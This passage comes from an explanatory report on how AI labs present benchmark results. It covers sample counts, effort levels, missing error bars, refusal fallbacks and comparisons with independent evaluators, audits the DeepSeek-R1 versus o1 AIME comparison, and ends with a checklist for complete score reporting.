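| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | max effort, default sampling | the rivals' own reports |
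| Muse Spark | 1 unless stated, 4 on GPQA Diamond, 15 on SWE-bench Verified | highest effort | the better of the rival's report and Meta's own run, for most tests |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) defines every Gemini score as pass@1 unless a note gives another measure, and it excludes majority voting and parallel attempts. Only SWE-Bench Pro and OSWorld-Verified were run five times. The document has no error bars. It reports competing models at their maximum reasoning setting where possible, but gives no thinking level for Gemini.

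Its SWE-Bench Pro runs use an internal version of Google's own scaffold, while most of the rivals' scores are self-reported. A gap in that row therefore reflects differences in scaffolds as well as models.

Older Google tables need more care. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists Deep Think's pass@1 score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad beside rival models' best-of-32 scores from the MathArena website.

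Google DeepMind's results page for Gemini 4 has no sample counts, settings or error bars. Its five scores on RiemannBench, a mathematics test, are 72.0%, 76.0%, 72.0%, 69.6% and 65.6%, all multiples of 0.8 points, which is the spacing that five runs on 25 problems would produce. If that is the design, Gemini 4 Argon's 4-point lead over GPT-6 Astra amounts to five more correct attempts out of 125, and the standard error of the gap could be as large as 5.5 points.

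**Anthropic.** The table's figures for Claude Fable 5 come from its system card, the document that accompanies a release, as summarised by Digital Applied (2026). On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safety refusal and continued with the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the restricted version without that fallback, scored 88% against Fable 5's 84.3%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, so it matters which name a score is reported under. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two newer versions are also one underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable.

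Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 first listed max as the effort level at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business. According to the changelog, Anthropic corrected this to high two days after publication. The correction implies that Anthropic ran the benchmark at more than one level, so a score from the best level would be somewhat inflated.

Anthropic sometimes cites error bars as a reason not to claim that two scores differ. Its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 describes the model's slightly lower accuracy than Mythos 5 on factual questions as "within error bars". Anthropic was comparing its own models, so the set-ups probably matched.

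The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without giving the number of runs or a margin of error. It does give the time per task for its computer-use result, which is 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's note that Fable 5.2's result leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model. The two scores therefore cover different sets of tasks. The effect may be small, since *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives the earlier Fable 5 a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks that model answered itself and 22.0% on all tasks.

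Meta gives the sample count for each benchmark, so a reader can estimate the missing error bars. If a single run on GPQA Diamond has a standard deviation of about 3 points, the mean of four runs has a standard error of about 1.5. If a single run on SWE-bench Verified has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the mean of fifteen runs has a standard error of about 0.4. A 2-point lead over a rival with equally many runs would be weak evidence of a real difference on GPQA Diamond and fairly strong evidence on SWE-bench Verified, at least for the tasks in those benchmarks.

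Meta takes the better of two scores for each rival model, which slightly inflates the rivals' scores and puts its own model at a disadvantage. It also names its exceptions to pass@1, such as using pass@5 on ZeroBench, a test of visual reasoning, but it doesn't state a sampling temperature.

xAI has changed its practice since the Grok 3 chart. Onyx Digital Intelligence (2026), in *The table was honest*, examined the launch table for Grok 4.6 and found effort levels in the Grok column headings and a footnote explaining that rivals get their best public score. Competitors had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks.

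Reports on open-weight models vary as much. Kili Technology notes that the technical report for Gemma 4, Google's open-weight family, doesn't identify the pass metric behind its score on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test that introduced pass^k, so the score could reflect success on one attempt or on several in a row. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 is still a better example to follow, because it gives the number of samples for each benchmark and the temperature, top-p and token limit.

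### Checking against independent scores

The easiest way to check a developer's score is to compare it with an outside evaluator's. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch measured 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. For Qwen 3, the developer reported 71.1% and Epoch measured 70.7%. For Mistral Large, the developer reported 48.6% and Epoch measured 51.3%. None of these differences is statistically significant, but a comparison this noisy would miss a developer's advantage of 3 or 4 points more than half the time.

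In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports a gap of that size, with scores 3 to 4 points below Google's for two Gemini models. The user notes that Artificial Analysis had found the same and asks how Google ran the test. Because two outside testers agree, chance is a less likely explanation. A different prompt could explain the gap, but a reader can't tell without knowing Google's method.

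The independent site Artificial Analysis names the measure for each test in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It uses pass^5 for a set of 80 analysis tasks and pass@1 for a set of 1,117 office tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would score 80% on pass@1 and about 33% on pass^5.

An error bar also needs a definition. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives Fable 5 a pass@1 of 65.5% ± 6.2 and Opus 4.8 45.3% ± 6.3. If the ranges are 95% intervals, the 20.2-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. If they are standard errors, the margin is about 17 points. Under either reading, Fable 5 leads and the next four models, between 40.8% and 45.3%, are too close to rank.

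### Auditing one comparison: DeepSeek-R1 and o1

DeepSeek's results table for R1 lists AIME 2024 scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 0.6-point gap equals 0.18 of a problem.

R1's score is an average over 64 samples per problem. DeepSeek took o1's score from OpenAI, and it is for the December 2024 version. OpenAI's September announcement gave 74.4% for a model it also called o1. R1 leads by 0.6 points in DeepSeek's table, but its lead over the September score would be 5.4 points. The two o1 scores differ by 4.8 points, eight times the lead in the table.

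Neither the table nor the score's label includes the number of samples used to calculate the 79.2%. A single run can't produce that score, because 79.2% of 30 problems is 23.76, which isn't a whole number. The smallest number of runs that fits is four, with 95 of 120 attempts correct.

The noise comes next. On AIME 2025, Abdin and colleagues measured single-run standard deviations of 4.3 points for R1 and 5.7 for o1. If the 2024 contest is similar, the gap has these margins:

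| o1's samples per problem | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for R1's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 points | −5.1 to 6.3 |
| 64 | 0.9 points | −1.1 to 2.3 |
| unlimited | 0.5 points | −0.5 to 1.7 |

Every interval includes zero, so the missing sample count doesn't affect the conclusion. Detecting a true lead of 0.6 points would take about 1,100 runs of each model, or about 33,000 outputs per model.

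These intervals cover only the 30 problems. A claim about contest mathematics in general must also account for the choice of problems, and a paired test would need o1's result on each problem, which the table doesn't include. If the difference between two models varies from problem to problem by the amount Miller considers plausible, the margin grows to about 12 points either way.

Different testers ran the two models, so the prompt, the answer checker and the treatment of unfinished outputs may have differed. Any of these differences could move a score by more than 0.6 points. AIME 2024 was also public before either model came out, so its problems may have been in either model's training data.

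Abdin and colleagues' 50 runs on the later contest, AIME 2025, are a partial check. o1 averaged 71.4% and R1 70.4%, which reverses the order, but the 1-point gap has a standard error of about 1 point.

For contest mathematics, this evidence is consistent with DeepSeek's broader claim that R1 performs comparably to o1. R1's 0.6-point lead is noise and does not justify ranking it above o1 on a leaderboard.

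### What a report should state

Whoever publishes a score can spare readers this detective work by stating:

- the exact model, who served it, and the dates of the test
- the benchmark, its version and the number of problems
- the measure, the number of samples per problem, and whether any voting or selection took place
- the decoding settings, or the effort level where the vendor fixes them
- the token limit, the prompt or scaffold, and the answer checker
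- how many attempts ended in truncation, refusal or a substitute model, and how they counted
- the standard error, and whether it includes the choice of problems

A report comparing two models should also give the paired difference in their scores, with its interval. It should evaluate both models the same way or list any differences in how they were evaluated. Publishing the outputs for each problem lets others calculate the rest.

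One sentence can hold the whole list. This one describes an invented model:

> Example-7B had a pass@1 of 71.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with figures included. We ran the October 3 weights ourselves in vLLM between October 12 and 14, 2026, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 32,768 tokens and the developer's chat template. The score is an average over 64 independently seeded samples per problem, with no voting or selection, graded by a checker that compares whole numbers. Of the 1,920 outputs, 25 hit the token limit and counted as failures, and none was a refusal or came from another model. The standard error is 0.7 points for these problems and 6.1 points if they are treated as a sample of contest mathematics in general.
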